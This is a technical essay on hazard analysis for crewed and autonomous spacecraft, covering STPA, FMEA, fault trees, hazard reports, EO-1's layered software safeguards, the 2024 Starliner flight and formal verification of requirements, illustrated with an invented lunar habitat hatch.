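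Morris and Massie object to starting with component failures and treating the result as an analysis of the whole system. The usual reply is that nobody meant FMEA to be used alone. Bayt, for example, requires top-down analysis as well. This reply concedes most of their argument, since Morris and Massie also want both kinds of analysis.

A well-done FHA covers some hazards that arise without failures. An analyst studying the lander would have considered "stop the engines at touchdown" happening too early and ranked it as catastrophic. The habitat's FHA likewise includes a false leak alarm in which every sensor works. However, the experts who drew the lander's fault tree had already identified the early shutdown, but had not worked out how functioning sensors and software that met its specification could cause it.

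### The four steps of STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such causes. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it from the idea that safety is a problem of control. Accidents happen when the commands that people and machines issue do not keep a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed. Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, describe four steps:

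1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and decides where the system begins and ends.
2. **Model the control structure.** A diagram shows each controller, human or automatic, with the commands it gives and the feedback it receives.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and looks for circumstances in which it would be hazardous. There are four ways this can happen: a controller does not give a command that is needed; gives one that is wrong or unnecessary; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or applies it for too long or stops too soon.
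4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why a controller might give the unsafe command, and why a correct command might not take effect.

Much of the last step concerns the controller's "process model", its internal picture of whatever it controls. *Safety-Driven Model-Based System Engineering Methodology Part I* (Herring, Owens and colleagues, 2007) explains that every controller needs such a model, which may have one or two variables for a thermostat and a great many for a spacecraft. Feedback keeps the model up to date. On Mars Polar Lander, the process model showed a leg on the ground while the lander was still hanging from its parachute, and later feedback did not correct it.

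The four kinds of unsafe control action resemble the deviations in an FHA. STPA mainly adds the diagram, which includes people as controllers, and a systematic search for causes in the information each controller has.

### STPA applied to "close hatch"

In the invented habitat, both the controller and the crew can close the hatch. The losses to prevent are death and injury. The hazards include people breathing air that is leaking away, people in the path of the hatch, and an injured person whom nobody can reach. The table applies the four ways to the controller's command and shows which earlier analyses cover each case.

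| Way the command is unsafe | Example | Earlier coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The controller does not close the hatch during a large leak while the crew sleep. | FHA and FMEA |
| Given when hazardous | The controller closes the hatch on someone in the opening. | FHA |
| | The controller drives the hatch shut while the crew are trying to reach an injured person after a leak. | None |
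| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The hatch starts to move before the countdown. | Software FMEA |
| Applied too long or stopped too soon | The motor keeps pushing against a blocked hatch, or stops before the hatch has sealed. | Hardware-software interaction analysis and FHA |

Most of these cases are familiar. The uncovered one leads to the following scenario.

Module B has a leak, and the controller correctly closes the hatch when both modules are at 96 kPa. An injured crew member in module B plugs the hole after the pressure there has fallen to 80 kPa. The crew in module A cannot open the hatch against the pressure difference, so they open the equalising valve required by the FHA. Air flows from A to B until both are at 88 kPa. With a valve eight centimetres across, the pressure in module A would drop by more than 6 kPa in the first ten seconds, exceeding the controller's 2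 kPa threshold for declaring a leak.

The controller therefore sounds the alarm and holds the hatch shut while the crew try to open it. If module A has a separate alarm switch set at 95 kPa, that switch also trips and appears to confirm the leak. The crew might reasonably get into their pressure shelter and leave the injured person alone.

Nothing has failed since the hole opened. The valve, sensors, controller and crew have done what the designers intended, so the FMEA has no row for this case. The FHA has a row for false leaks, but that row lists the valve as the crew's way out and omits that using it can cause another false leak. An analyst using STPA has a good chance of noticing this, because the control diagram shows that the crew can change the same pressure the controller measures. A team that wrote stories around its FHA rows, as Wasson and colleagues did, might also find it.

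One solution is for the controller to monitor the total amount of air whenever the valve is open. The modules have equal volumes, so at a constant temperature the sum of their pressures is a good measure of that amount. Equalising leaves the sum at 176 kPa (96 + 80, then 88 + 88), while a real leak would reduce it.

### Comparing the methods

The best-known comparison of systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) with fault tree analysis on a spacecraft concerns the HTV, an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The HTV approached to within ten metres of the International Space Station, where the crew switched off its thrusters and had 99 seconds to catch it with a robotic arm. If they ran out of time, or the HTV drifted out of the capture zone, they had to reactivate it before it could hit the station. *Hazard Analysis of Complex Spacecraft Using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Ishimatsu, Leveson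 and colleagues, 2014) reports that STPA found every hazardous scenario in the fault tree used to certify the HTV, as well as causes that the fault tree did not include.

An earlier paper by the group, *Modeling and Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, compares the causes found by STPA and fault tree analysis for one of the eight types of hazardous control behaviour they identified, late reactivation of a drifting HTV. Five groups of causes appeared in both analyses, mainly equipment failures, a missing command and physical disturbances. Another nine appeared only in the STPA, including delayed commands, wrong position data, a frozen camera picture, outdated advice from the ground, and a crew who believed the HTV was active when it was not. None appeared only in the fault tree.

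This is useful evidence, but the comparison was not an even contest:

- **The analysts differed.** Leveson, who invented STPA, was on the team. The fault tree came from an ordinary development project.
- **The STPA came later.** The team examined a finished vehicle that had already flown, and had its hazard reports to consult.
- **The scope may have differed.** "Crew mistakes" counted as an STPA-only cause, but a fault tree can include human error if its authors choose to put it there.
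- **The counts depend on the level of detail.** "HTV component failures" is a single cause in the STPA, whereas an FMEA would list many failure modes under it.
- **The practical benefit is unclear.** Ishimatsu and colleagues state that the HTV's design and operations already controlled the additional causes, although they also list confirming this as future work. They do not report how many hours either analysis took.

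The comparison was also with a fault tree, not an FMEA. Published comparisons of STPA with FMEA disagree. Elizebeth and colleagues cite several studies in which STPA found every cause the older methods had found, and more. They also cite a trial on a car's forward collision avoidance system in which STPA found more hazards from software errors and FMEA found more from component failures. The trial's result seems more plausible as a general rule, because an FMEA analyst has to go through the parts one by one, while an STPA analyst can stop at "the sensor gives wrong feedback".

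The argument for using STPA on rockets rests more on how accidents have changed. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, explain that early losses often came from electrical or mechanical failures, whereas modern ones increasingly involve software and interactions between components. The spread of autonomous flight termination, in which a rocket's own computer decides whether to destroy it, adds to the problem because the computer could wrongly destroy a healthy rocket even if no part is broken. Rising and Leveson apply STPA to a hypothetical small rocket and its safety system, which demonstrates the procedure but cannot show how many real accidents it would prevent.

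They also criticise FMECA for often reaching designers too late, and cite an estimate that designers make 70 to 80 percent of safety-related decisions at the concept stage. However, they acknowledge that a functional FMECA can begin that early and that analysts can check its completeness as they break down each function. In their account, projects often leave this work until late in development. This delay is a fault in how projects use the method, and a late STPA would have the same problem.

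*Safety guided design analysis in multi-purposed Japanese unmanned transfer vehicle*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, points out that Japan's space agency lost an astronomy satellite in 2016 although it had developed the satellite in much the same way as earlier ones. The thesis infers that traditional safety analysis can no longer manage the complexity of space systems. Even if the accident reveals a gap in traditional analysis, it does not establish that STPA would have closed that gap.

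STPA can also take a great deal of work. Elizebeth and colleagues used it to study electric air taxis flying between London Heliport and Silverstone, with help from regulators, operators, air traffic services, manufacturers and helicopter pilots. The results grew quickly:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions identified | 317 |
| High-priority actions analysed for causes | 110 |
| Causal factors found for those actions | 377 |
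| Safety requirements derived | 432 |
| Distinct high-priority requirements | 124 |
| High-priority requirements that existing rules or procedures did not cover | 56 |

The 56 gaps are a valuable result. But the team took only about a third of the unsafe control actions through to the last step, chosen partly by expert judgement, and would have missed any scenario hidden among the other 207. The number of experts also makes it hard to tell how much of the result came from STPA and how much from having those people examine the same system together.

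A fairer test would give two equally experienced teams the same documents and amount of time, then have independent engineers check which findings were real. The results would still depend partly on the analysts' skill. Morris and Massie generally regard fault trees as a way to analyse known hazards, but they accept that a skilled analyst can use one to discover new hazards by not defining every branch as a failure.

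### Using the methods together

The methods combine well because each lacks something that another provides. Standard STPA does not rank risks, so some teams add an FMEA to rank them. Others have combined STPA with the aviation guideline ARP4761 to design flight controls for air taxis.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) combines STPA with a method closer to FHA to analyse a two-armed robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. The team first considered what would happen if each of the robot's services were omitted, unrequested, early, late or provided with a wrong value, then used STPA for the commands that pass between people and the robot. Many of the hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, so the team added requirements that made safety less dependent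 on perfect human timing. The robot is an early prototype, but using the two methods this way would suit a space habitat in which crew and software both control a hatch.

For the habitat, the FHA should come first, because its severity classes identify the commands that warrant a full STPA. The analyst can then apply STPA to "close hatch" while the controller's rules are still easy to change. The later FMEA has to cover anything the STPA added.

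The rule based on total air, for example, depends on pressure readings from both modules. If module B's sensor froze at 80 kPa while the crew were equalising the pressure, the controller would register the fall in module A but not the rise in module B. It would calculate that air was escaping and hold the hatch shut, so the new rule needs its own row in the FMEA.

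## Combining the results into a safety assessment

The habitat's FHA, FMEA and STPA describe parts of the same few accidents. An FHA row gives an accident's severity, several FMEA rows give failures that could cause it, and the STPA scenario with the equalising valve shows how it could happen without a failure. Engineers combine these results in a hazard report, which covers one hazard and everything that could turn it into an accident.

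### The hazard report

ECSS's *Hazard analysis* (2008) treats an accident as a chain from a cause, through one or more events, to a consequence. In its example, a driver on an icy road turns sharply, loses control and dies. Delaying the journey would eliminate the hazard, and gritting the road would reduce it. Driving slowly and fitting snow chains or an airbag are hazard controls, which break the chain at different points. Engineers reduce or control a hazard when they cannot eliminate it.

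The FHA supplies the severity of the consequence, and the FMEA supplies many of the causes. For the invented habitat, a report on the hazard "large leak while the hatch is open" would have a severity of catastrophic and might include these rows:

| Cause of harm | Source | Control | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hatch drive has seized. | FMEA row HD-01 | The crew shut the hatch by hand. | Volunteers shut it without power in 30 seconds. |
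| The detector misses the leak. | FMEA row LD-01 | A separate pressure switch sounds the alarm at 95 kPa. | Engineers lower the pressure in a test chamber while the detector reports "no leak". |
| The crew sleep through the alarm or misunderstand it. | Assumed response in the FHA | The alarm is loud and gives one instruction. | Sleeping volunteers take part in timed drills. |
| A power cut stops both the motor and the alarm. | Common-cause analysis | The alarm has its own battery. | Engineers cut the main power during a simulated leak. |

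The third row is included because the FHA had lowered a severity rating based on a crew response that nobody had tested. In the hazard report, that response is a control and, like any other control, needs its own evidence.

The residual risk is the danger that remains after all this. In the habitat, a cable could block the hatch for longer than the crew can safely wait, or a hole could be too large for anyone to respond to. Somebody has to accept that risk explicitly. For Gateway, a space station designed for lunar orbit, *Gateway Program Safety and Mission Assurance Integration* (Vaccaro and Castillo, 2023) describes a system that keeps most discussion close to the people who know the design and sends the most worrying hazards to the programme's managers.

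A control in one hazard report can be a cause in another. Automatic hatch closure protects the crew from a leak, but it is also a cause in the report on crushing and separation. Making the hatch close faster would reduce the risk from a leak but increase the risk covered by the other report, so the two reports need cross-references.

The reports also determine how carefully programmers must work. NASA classifies software as safety-critical if it contributes to a hazard, controls one, or detects a hazardous state and responds to it. The habitat's leak detector meets all three criteria. NASA's *SWE-134* requires such software to start and restart in a known safe state. This is hard to apply to the hatch because an open hatch is deadly in a leak and a moving one can injure someone. After a restart, the controller should probably leave the hatch where it is, sound the alarm and take new readings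 before it moves anything.

### Fault trees and common causes

Analysts use a fault tree to work out which combinations of causes are enough to kill the crew, which a list of causes does not show. They connect the causes beneath the unwanted event with "and" where all of them are necessary and "or" where any one is sufficient. The unwanted event at the top usually comes from the FHA, and many of the causes at the bottom come from the FMEA.

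Suppose a large leak begins while the habitat's crew are asleep. The hatch stays open if automatic closure fails and the crew do not shut it by hand in time. Suppose automatic closure fails in one leak out of 100, mostly because the detector misses the leak, and the crew fail in one out of ten. If these failures are independent, the hatch stays open in one leak out of 1,000.

Now suppose the motor and the alarm share a power supply that is down 0.1 percent of the time. During a power cut the hatch does not move and nobody wakes, so the tree needs another branch:

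P(hatch stays open) ≈ 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.002

The shared supply doubles the risk. Giving the alarm its own battery reduces the new branch's probability to about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, because the alarm can then wake the crew to shut the hatch by hand.

A set of failures sufficient to cause the top event is called a cut set. The power cut was a cut set with a single member, so the original design was not single-fault tolerant, however rare power cuts might be. Common-cause analysis looks for such cases by checking each "and" in the tree for a single event that could cause all the failures joined by that "and". Dissimilar systems can still fail from the same cause. Bayt gives the example of two whose power cables run through the same conduit, where one cut would disable both.

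Bottom-up analysis can also help find these combinations. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless et al., 2024) recommends including the loss of several functions at once in a functional FMEA, even if the spacecraft only has to tolerate one failure. Losing communication and navigation together has nearly caused missions to fail, although either loss alone may be manageable. If a combination is dangerous, the designers know they must keep those functions on separate equipment.

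### Loss-of-crew probability

Analysts can extend the fault tree to estimate the probability of losing the crew. Suppose that the chance of a large leak during a six-month stay is one in 2,000 and that the crew die if the hatch stays open. With the battery in place, the hatch stays open in about 1.1 of every 1,000 leaks, so the probability of losing the crew this way is about one in 1.8 million.

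That figure depends heavily on the detector, and the habitat's engineers have too few real leaks to measure how often it misses one. If they assume it misses every leak, the hatch stays open whenever the crew are too slow, which is one leak in ten. The probability of losing the crew then rises by a factor of about 90, to one in 20,000, even though the design is the same.

The estimates are still useful for comparing designs. In this case they show that the crew's response matters far more than the motor's reliability. NASA also sets limits on the probability of losing a crew and divides them among a mission's vehicles and equipment. The agency's Administrator must be told if the risk exceeds a certain level.

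Hodson and colleagues explain why NASA sets probability limits as well as failure tolerance requirements. The tolerance requirement prevents a designer from arguing that a part is too reliable to fail. The probability limit prevents a designer from meeting that requirement with a spare that barely reduces the risk, and it may force the design to tolerate more failures than the requirement specifies.

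### NASA's rules for crews beyond low Earth orbit

A NASA habitat on the Moon would come under HEOMD-003, the human-rating document that Bayt prepared. Its Revision B took effect on 21 May 2024 and clarified how designers should use autonomy in hazard controls. The Orion capsule, the Space Launch System rocket and their ground systems follow separate rules.

HEOMD-003 requires a crewed system to tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophe. The design and safety analyses determine whether a hazard needs more failure tolerance. Some items, such as the main structure and the walls of a pressure vessel, are exempt because a spare would be impractical. Engineers control those hazards with approved standards and safety margins. Any other exemption needs the agreement of NASA's technical authorities and the director of the Johnson Space Center, and the request must cover how long the crew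 are exposed, the time to effect and the item's flight history.

The habitat's walls would therefore be exempt, but its hatch would not. The hatch can be closed by motor or by hand, which gives two ways to isolate a leak. The pressure shelters would not count as a third, because they are emergency equipment. A strict reviewer might object that the hatch, like the shelters, only responds to a leak that has already happened. The designers should settle this with NASA early, since the answer could change how many hatches they need.

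A crewed system must also be able to perform every function whose loss would be catastrophic without help from Earth. This includes emergency and abort functions, where the goal is to cover every case. The programme decides how much further to extend this independence, with the goal of freeing critical functions from all external control. The rule does not require artificial intelligence, since the crew can also perform a function manually, for example with a hand crank.

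The rule on software requires developers to try to prevent hazardous behaviour, but Bayt accepts that they can rarely prove its absence in a complex program. The system must therefore be able to limit the harm when critical software misbehaves, and a wrong output counts as misbehaviour even if the program is running normally. This suits learned components well because it does not depend on finding the cause of the wrong output. The document also has rules on crew error, warnings and overrides.

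### How time to effect decides who may act

A control works only if someone or something can apply it in time. ECSS divides the time between a cause and its consequence into the time until detection and the time left afterwards. Both the decision about what to do and the action itself must fit into the time left.

For a leak, both parts follow from the earlier formula for escaping air. Written as a rate of loss, and with one factor added, it becomes

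dp/dt = −p/τ, where τ = V / (0.58 · C · A · c)

The new factor C is the discharge coefficient, which allows for the fact that a real hole passes less air than a perfectly smooth one. It is 0.8 here. If the temperature stays constant, the time for the pressure to fall from p₁ to p₂ is

t = τ · ln(p₁/p₂)

The calculation below uses the volume of one module, 50 cubic metres, because a person in the leaking module has only that module's air if the hatch closes. The limit is 70 kPa, roughly the pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres, where most people can still think and move fairly normally. The separate pressure switch detects the leak at 95 kPa.

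| | 10 mm hole | 30 mm hole |
|---|---|---|
| Time constant τ | About 4,000 s | About 444 s |
| Time to detection (101 to 95 kPa) | 245 s | 27 s |
| Time left to decide and act (95 to 70 kPa) | 1,221 s | 136 s |
| Total | About 24 minutes | Under 3 minutes |

The next table compares the time left with the time each possible decision-maker needs. The crew's times come from the FHA. Mission control's five minutes are an assumption, probably an optimistic one.

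| Who decides | Time needed after detection | 10 mm hole | 30 mm hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission control | 390 s: 300 to study the data and agree, and 90 for the crew to gather and shut the hatch | In time | Too late |
| Crew | 150 s: 60 to wake and understand, 60 to gather and 30 to shut the hatch | In time | 14 s too late |
| Controller | 15 s: a ten-second countdown and five seconds to close | In time | In time |

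With the 10 mm hole, the controller does not need to move the hatch. It can warn the crew and leave the decision to them, who have plenty of time to get advice from Earth. (On Mars, the crew could wait for that advice only if a signal and its reply took less than about 14 minutes.) But advice cannot be the only control, because the crew must be able to survive without it.

The result for the 30 mm hole is less clear than it appears in the table. If the hatch is open until the crew shut it, air from both modules feeds the leak and the crew have about 271 seconds, which is enough. An analyst could rely on the crew to isolate this leak, provided that the hatch is open, everyone wakes and nobody stays behind in the leaking module. Those conditions belong in the hazard report. With a 50 mm hole, the crew would have only about 98 seconds after detection, even with the air of both modules, so the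 controller must be able to close the hatch by itself.

Automatic closure also leaves anyone shut in the leaking module little time to take shelter. With the 30 mm hole, a sleeping person needs 60 seconds to wake and another 60 to seal the shelter, so the margin is 16 seconds.

The controller does not need to know the size of the hole. Since τ equals the pressure divided by the rate at which it is falling, the time left is

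t = (p / |dp/dt|) · ln(p/70)

If the pressure is 95 kPa and falling by 0.1 kPa per second, about 290 seconds remain if the hatch stays as it is. Closing an open hatch would halve that time for anyone on the leaking side. The formula assumes a real leak, so it would give a false and alarming result if someone were filling the airlock in an emergency.

Software should control hazards without human intervention only where people would be too slow, because it can mistakenly take any action that it can take alone. Akin, Atkins and colleagues (2004), in *An Autonomous Software Safety System for a Dexterous Space Robot*, found that the tip of their robot's arm moved too fast for a human to stop it in time, so they made the hazard control fully automatic.

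### Three options for common-mode software failure

Time to effect also determines what designers can do about a software error that affects every computer at once. A hardware fault usually affects one device, which the others can outvote, but computers running the same program can all fail together and leave no healthy majority. HEOMD-003 gives three options for dealing with such an error.

| Option | When it applies | What it requires |
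|---|---|---|
| Tolerate the failure | Whenever possible; this is the preferred option. | Dissimilar software or another independent means fully controls the hazard. |
| Recover in time | The software can be working again before the catastrophe. | Engineers determine the time available and verify the recovery plan. |
| Accept the risk | Tolerance at system level would be unreasonable, or the mission phase leaves too little time for any control. | NASA approves an exemption, and the software still needs a strategy for recovering from any faulty state. |

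Suppose the habitat's controllers all crash and take 90 seconds to restart. With the 10 mm hole, more than 1,100 seconds remain after the restart, so recovery is a sound option. With the 30 mm hole, only 46 seconds remain. The controllers could still close the hatch, but a sleeping person who depended on them for the alarm could not reach the shelter in time. The design therefore has to tolerate the crash, so it includes a pressure switch and a hand-operated hatch that use no software. This works only if the alarm does not pass through the controllers, which is easy to get wrong in the wiring.

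Accepting the risk might be the only choice in the last seconds of a landing, when a restart would take longer than the remaining descent. Bayt calls such periods "blackout zones". An exemption requires the programme to identify these periods and explain why the chance of a common software failure is low enough.

### EO-1: safeguards in several layers

For example, engineers turned a list of hazards into controls for autonomous software on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), an uncrewed NASA satellite. The software, part of the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, could analyze the satellite's images, detect an event such as a flood or an eruption, and schedule another image of the same place. Its planner worked on a scale of tens of minutes, and its executive responded within seconds. Both ran above the satellite's original flight software, which had its own fault protection.

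As Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, explain, experts on each part of the satellite studied the commands that the new software could issue and listed the ways in which these might harm the satellite. For each hazard, the team proposed safeguards at four levels and built every one that took a reasonable effort. Two of the hazards looked like this:

| Level | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument faces the Sun |
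|---|---|---|
| Ground operations | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command soon enough. | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open. |
| Planner | Schedule both commands together, within the time limit. | Schedule turns only when the covers are closed. |
| Executive | Switch the instrument off if it has been on too long. | Block any turn while the covers are open. |
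| Flight software | Shut the instrument down. | Enter safe mode if the covers are open near the Sun. |

The four levels are not necessarily independent controls. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model of the satellite. This kept the two consistent, but an error in the model could pass straight into the check. The paper's own example may contain such an error. According to the text and the programmers' comments, an instrument's cover must be open during calibration, but the printed model and the check generated from it both require it to be closed. This may only be a misprint, but if the error had been real, the executive could not have caught it. The flight software is a better safeguard because other engineers had written it before the experiment.

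Tran and colleagues describe four anomalies in orbit. In each, the equipment in question was working and the autonomous software had a wrong picture of it:

- **April 2004.** A timing bug made a successful step in processing a picture look like a failure. The planner had already committed itself to the next step, but the executive blocked it. The planner then cancelled a later step that depended on the same data.
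- **July 2004.** The executive refused to start a transmission to Earth because the transmitter's voltage was outside the expected range. The range applied only when the transmitter was on. Operators sent the pictures down manually. Meanwhile, the executive had also refused to erase the pictures, since they had not yet reached the ground.
- **January 2005.** Operators switched the transmitter on by hand for an unscheduled contact. This conflicted with the planner's schedule, so it deleted the next contact. It did not restore the contact after they had switched the transmitter off.
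- **February 2005.** The processor was so busy that the executive did not register that a cover had closed. It repeated the command, which did no harm.

The layers protected the satellite every time, but the trade-off was some skipped image processing and two ground contacts that the software failed to start. This was worthwhile for EO-1, which passed over ground stations about eight times a day. Most of the safeguards worked by blocking actions, and a satellite that does nothing for a few hours is usually safe. In FHA terms, they suited must-not-work functions. A habitat with this design would have several layers able to stop the hatch from closing and perhaps only one able to close it, which would be dangerous in a leak.

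### Starliner's crewed flight in 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule flew its first crew to the International Space Station in June 2024. The flight is an unusually well-documented case of a safety assessment with gaps, one of which engineers found just before launch.

In May 2024, Boeing was investigating a small helium leak in the propulsion system of Starliner, which uses helium to pressurise its propellant. During the investigation, engineers reviewed the rest of the system and found a combination of failures that would leave the crew unable to return. To leave orbit, Starliner has to slow down with a deorbit burn. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA, Boeing, ULA Decide to Proceed with Starliner CFT on June 1* (2024) lists three ways of doing this: with four large thrusters, two large thrusters, or eight small ones. The thrusters sit together in housings called doghouses, and losing two helium manifolds,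 the pipes that distribute the gas, in neighbouring doghouses could rule out all three options.

Engineers devised a fourth method, which used four small thrusters in two burns of about ten minutes each, 80 minutes apart. The crew tried it out before launch. Boeing's programme manager told reporters that the dangerous case made up less than one percent of the possible combinations of failures, according to SpaceNews. However small that share, the propulsion system had to tolerate any two faults during the deorbit burn, and investigators later found that it had lacked this capability since early development (SpaceQ, 2026).

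An FMEA that considered one failure at a time would not have found this. A fault tree for "no deorbit burn" could have, if the analysts had traced each thruster back to its helium supply. Starliner's service module has eight helium manifolds, which form 28 pairs, so checking every pair against the three methods would have taken little work. But the analysts would first have had to recognise that the manifold was the item that mattered, which is easier in hindsight.

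NASA and Boeing also judged before launch that the helium leak was an isolated defect. NASA's programme manager, Steve Stich, said analysis had made them confident that there was no common-cause failure. During the mission, seven of the eight manifolds leaked. The investigators considered the most probable cause to be seal degradation from contact with the oxidiser, with poorly sized seals contributing. A leaking manifold can still work while the helium lasts, so the seven leaks were not seven complete failures. But one cause was affecting nearly all the manifolds, which undermined the argument that losing two was a remote possibility.

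As Starliner approached the station, its FDIR logic shut off five of the small thrusters. The spacecraft could no longer move forward and had only limited control over pitch and yaw, so it could not dock. The crew and controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and Starliner then docked. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that the investigators supported the decision to recover the thrusters and dock, because backing away to try again or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse.

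The thrusters had a real problem. The investigators' most probable explanation is that deformed Teflon parts in the valves restricted the flow of oxidiser, some of which turned to vapour, while the demands of the guidance system added to the strain. A response from the FDIR logic was therefore justified, but four of the thrusters worked again afterwards, so the logic had removed equipment that the spacecraft still needed. Hodson and colleagues describe the trade-off. Logic tuned to catch every failed component will also reject some usable ones and can exhaust the spares, whereas less sensitive logic will leave some bad components running.

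Neither enabling nor disabling the FDIR logic is safe for every phase of a flight. A thruster that sticks on near the station could cause a collision, so disabling the logic would remove an important hazard control. The software could check how each shutdown would affect the whole spacecraft before making it. If losing one more thruster would mean losing control, the software could try a brief test firing or ask the crew. With or without this check, the hazard report on loss of control should have a separate row for "FDIR shuts off too many thrusters".

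NASA brought Starliner back without its crew in September 2024, and Wilmore and Williams came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. According to The Space Review, the software that would have shut off malfunctioning thrusters was inactive during Starliner's return. Two thrusters on the service module ran hotter than expected but kept working. A thruster on the crew capsule did not fire during the descent, which left only one thruster for control in one direction. The investigators concluded that a crew aboard would have died if that thruster had also failed.

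NASA published the investigation report on 19 February 2026 and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. Tests before the first of these, in 2019, had suggested that the thrusters might get hotter than Boeing had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this. In the terms of a hazard report, the control was a thruster qualified for its environment, and NASA relied on it although its verification was incomplete.

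The investigators identified three root causes, all organisational. NASA's hands-off contract had given it too little insight into the design, Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, and NASA's programme accepted more risk because it was so keen to have two companies flying crews. Some interviewees felt that, during the debate over the crew's return, NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe instead of Boeing having to show that it was safe. When the burden of proof is reversed in this way, assessors treat an unverified control as working until someone shows that it has failed.

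## Using the results to verify autonomous behaviour

Each control in a hazard report is meant to prevent some harm, and verification has to show that it does. For a pressure wall, a strength test may be enough. Software that makes decisions is harder to verify, because engineers first have to define a right decision precisely enough for a test or proof to detect a wrong one. The FHA and FMEA already contain much of the information they need to do this.

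### From a table row to a check

An FHA row describes something that must not happen, so engineers can restate it as a safety property, a condition that must hold at every moment. An FMEA row describes a failure and the response that should contain it. Engineers can test this by injecting the failure and comparing the actual response with the expected one. They then decide whether to get evidence for each hazard control by proving that it works, testing it, or monitoring it in operation.

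The table does this for two rows from the invented habitat.

| Step | FHA row: hatch closes with someone on the leaking side | FMEA row LD-01: detector misses a large leak |
|---|---|---|
| Control in the row | The controller sounds a countdown before it closes the hatch. | A separate pressure switch sounds the alarm at 95 kPa. |
| Property or injected fault | The controller never drives the hatch shut before the countdown has finished. | Engineers hold the detector's output at "no leak" while the pressure falls as it would through a five-centimetre hole. |
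| Expected result | No sequence of events breaks the property. | The alarm sounds after about 16 seconds, and the hatch does not move. |
| Prove | A model checker explores the controller's logic. | An engineer traces the wiring to confirm that the alarm does not depend on the controller. |
| Test | Engineers restart the controller halfway through a countdown. | Engineers lower the pressure in a test chamber. |
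| Monitor | A separate circuit withholds motor power until the countdown ends. | Software compares the switch with the pressure sensors during a weekly check. |

The injected fault has to match the failure mode, which in LD-01 is a detector that keeps running but gives wrong readings. If engineers unplugged the detector instead, the controller might notice the missing data and sound the alarm itself, and the test would pass without involving the pressure switch. The LD-01 test does not measure how often the detector misses leaks, because it assumes that the detector has missed this one.

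### Structured requirements

The countdown property still leaves room for argument. It could apply to a crew member who presses the "close" button, or only to the controller. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) reduces this ambiguity by giving engineers fixed fields to fill in, such as the operating mode, the condition, the component, the timing and the response. In the tool's structured English, the property becomes:

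*Whenever motor_closing & automatic HatchController shall immediately satisfy countdown_finished*

FRET translates this into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time:

G((motor_closing ∧ automatic) → countdown_finished)

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The property now clearly excludes closure by the crew. But it also holds if "automatic" is never true, perhaps because a programmer has connected the wrong signal, so engineers should check that the condition can occur.

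A controller that never moved the hatch would satisfy this property perfectly, and the crew could die in the first large leak. A must-not-work property therefore needs a must-work property beside it:

G(large_leak → F hatch_sealed)

F is too weak here because it means "now or at some later moment", so a hatch that sealed a week after the leak would satisfy it. Some versions of temporal logic add deadlines. Replacing F with F[0,15] requires the hatch to seal within 15 seconds, the time the controller needs to finish its countdown and close the hatch. The design cannot meet that requirement when a cable blocks the hatch, so the engineers have to add an exception and state what the controller must do instead.

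The meaning of "until" can also determine whether a controller can satisfy a requirement. Suppose an alarm must sound until the crew acknowledge it. FRET uses a "weak" form of "until", which allows the alarm to sound forever if they never do. The "strong" form would also require the crew to acknowledge it eventually, which no controller can guarantee.

*Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) takes 116 requirements from 14 publications and rewrites them for FRET to find out which kinds recur in space robotics. Of these, 41 fit existing patterns for robots, 53 are variants of known or new patterns, and 18 fit five new patterns, which cover mission phases, sending data, reconnecting, staying inside an area and keeping out of one. The remaining four need further study.

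Nearly all of the five experts consulted noticed that the catalogue had no patterns for error handling, fault tolerance or recovery. One suggestion was to add patterns based on FMEA. This gap is serious for safety engineers but looks easy to fill, because an FMEA row already contains most of the parts of a pattern such as "In [phase], upon [failure mode], [component] shall perform [compensating provision] within [time to effect]."

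Translating a requirement into formal notation can also change its meaning. One requirement in the catalogue is that at least one side of an aircraft's cockpit must be the "pilot flying" side. The formal version limits "PilotFlying" to 1 or less. If that variable counts the sides, the formula means "at most one" and allows a cockpit with no pilot flying side. A tool could prove that a design satisfies the formula without anyone noticing the error.

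Nested operators are also easy to get wrong. G(hatch_moving → ¬person_in_opening), where ¬ means "not", requires the opening to be clear of people whenever the hatch is moving. G(hatch_moving → G ¬person_in_opening) requires it to stay clear forever once the hatch first moves. Etumi and colleagues describe their keep-out pattern, which has the first form, as stricter than an older pattern with the second form, but the older one is stricter under the usual meaning of G, which includes the present. If specialists can make this mistake, engineers should test each formula on a few sample histories, including some that it ought to reject.

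### Model checking and the Remote Agent case

A model checker explores every state that a simplified version of a program can reach. If a state violates a specified property, the tool prints the steps that led there. Model checking is especially useful when several tasks run at once, because testers have little control over the order in which the tasks act.

Remote Agent, the software that briefly ran the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, is the classic spaceflight case of verifying autonomous behaviour. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues checked part of its executive against two properties with the SPIN model checker. The properties were that a task must release all its locks before it ends, and that it must eventually stop if a condition it relies on no longer holds.

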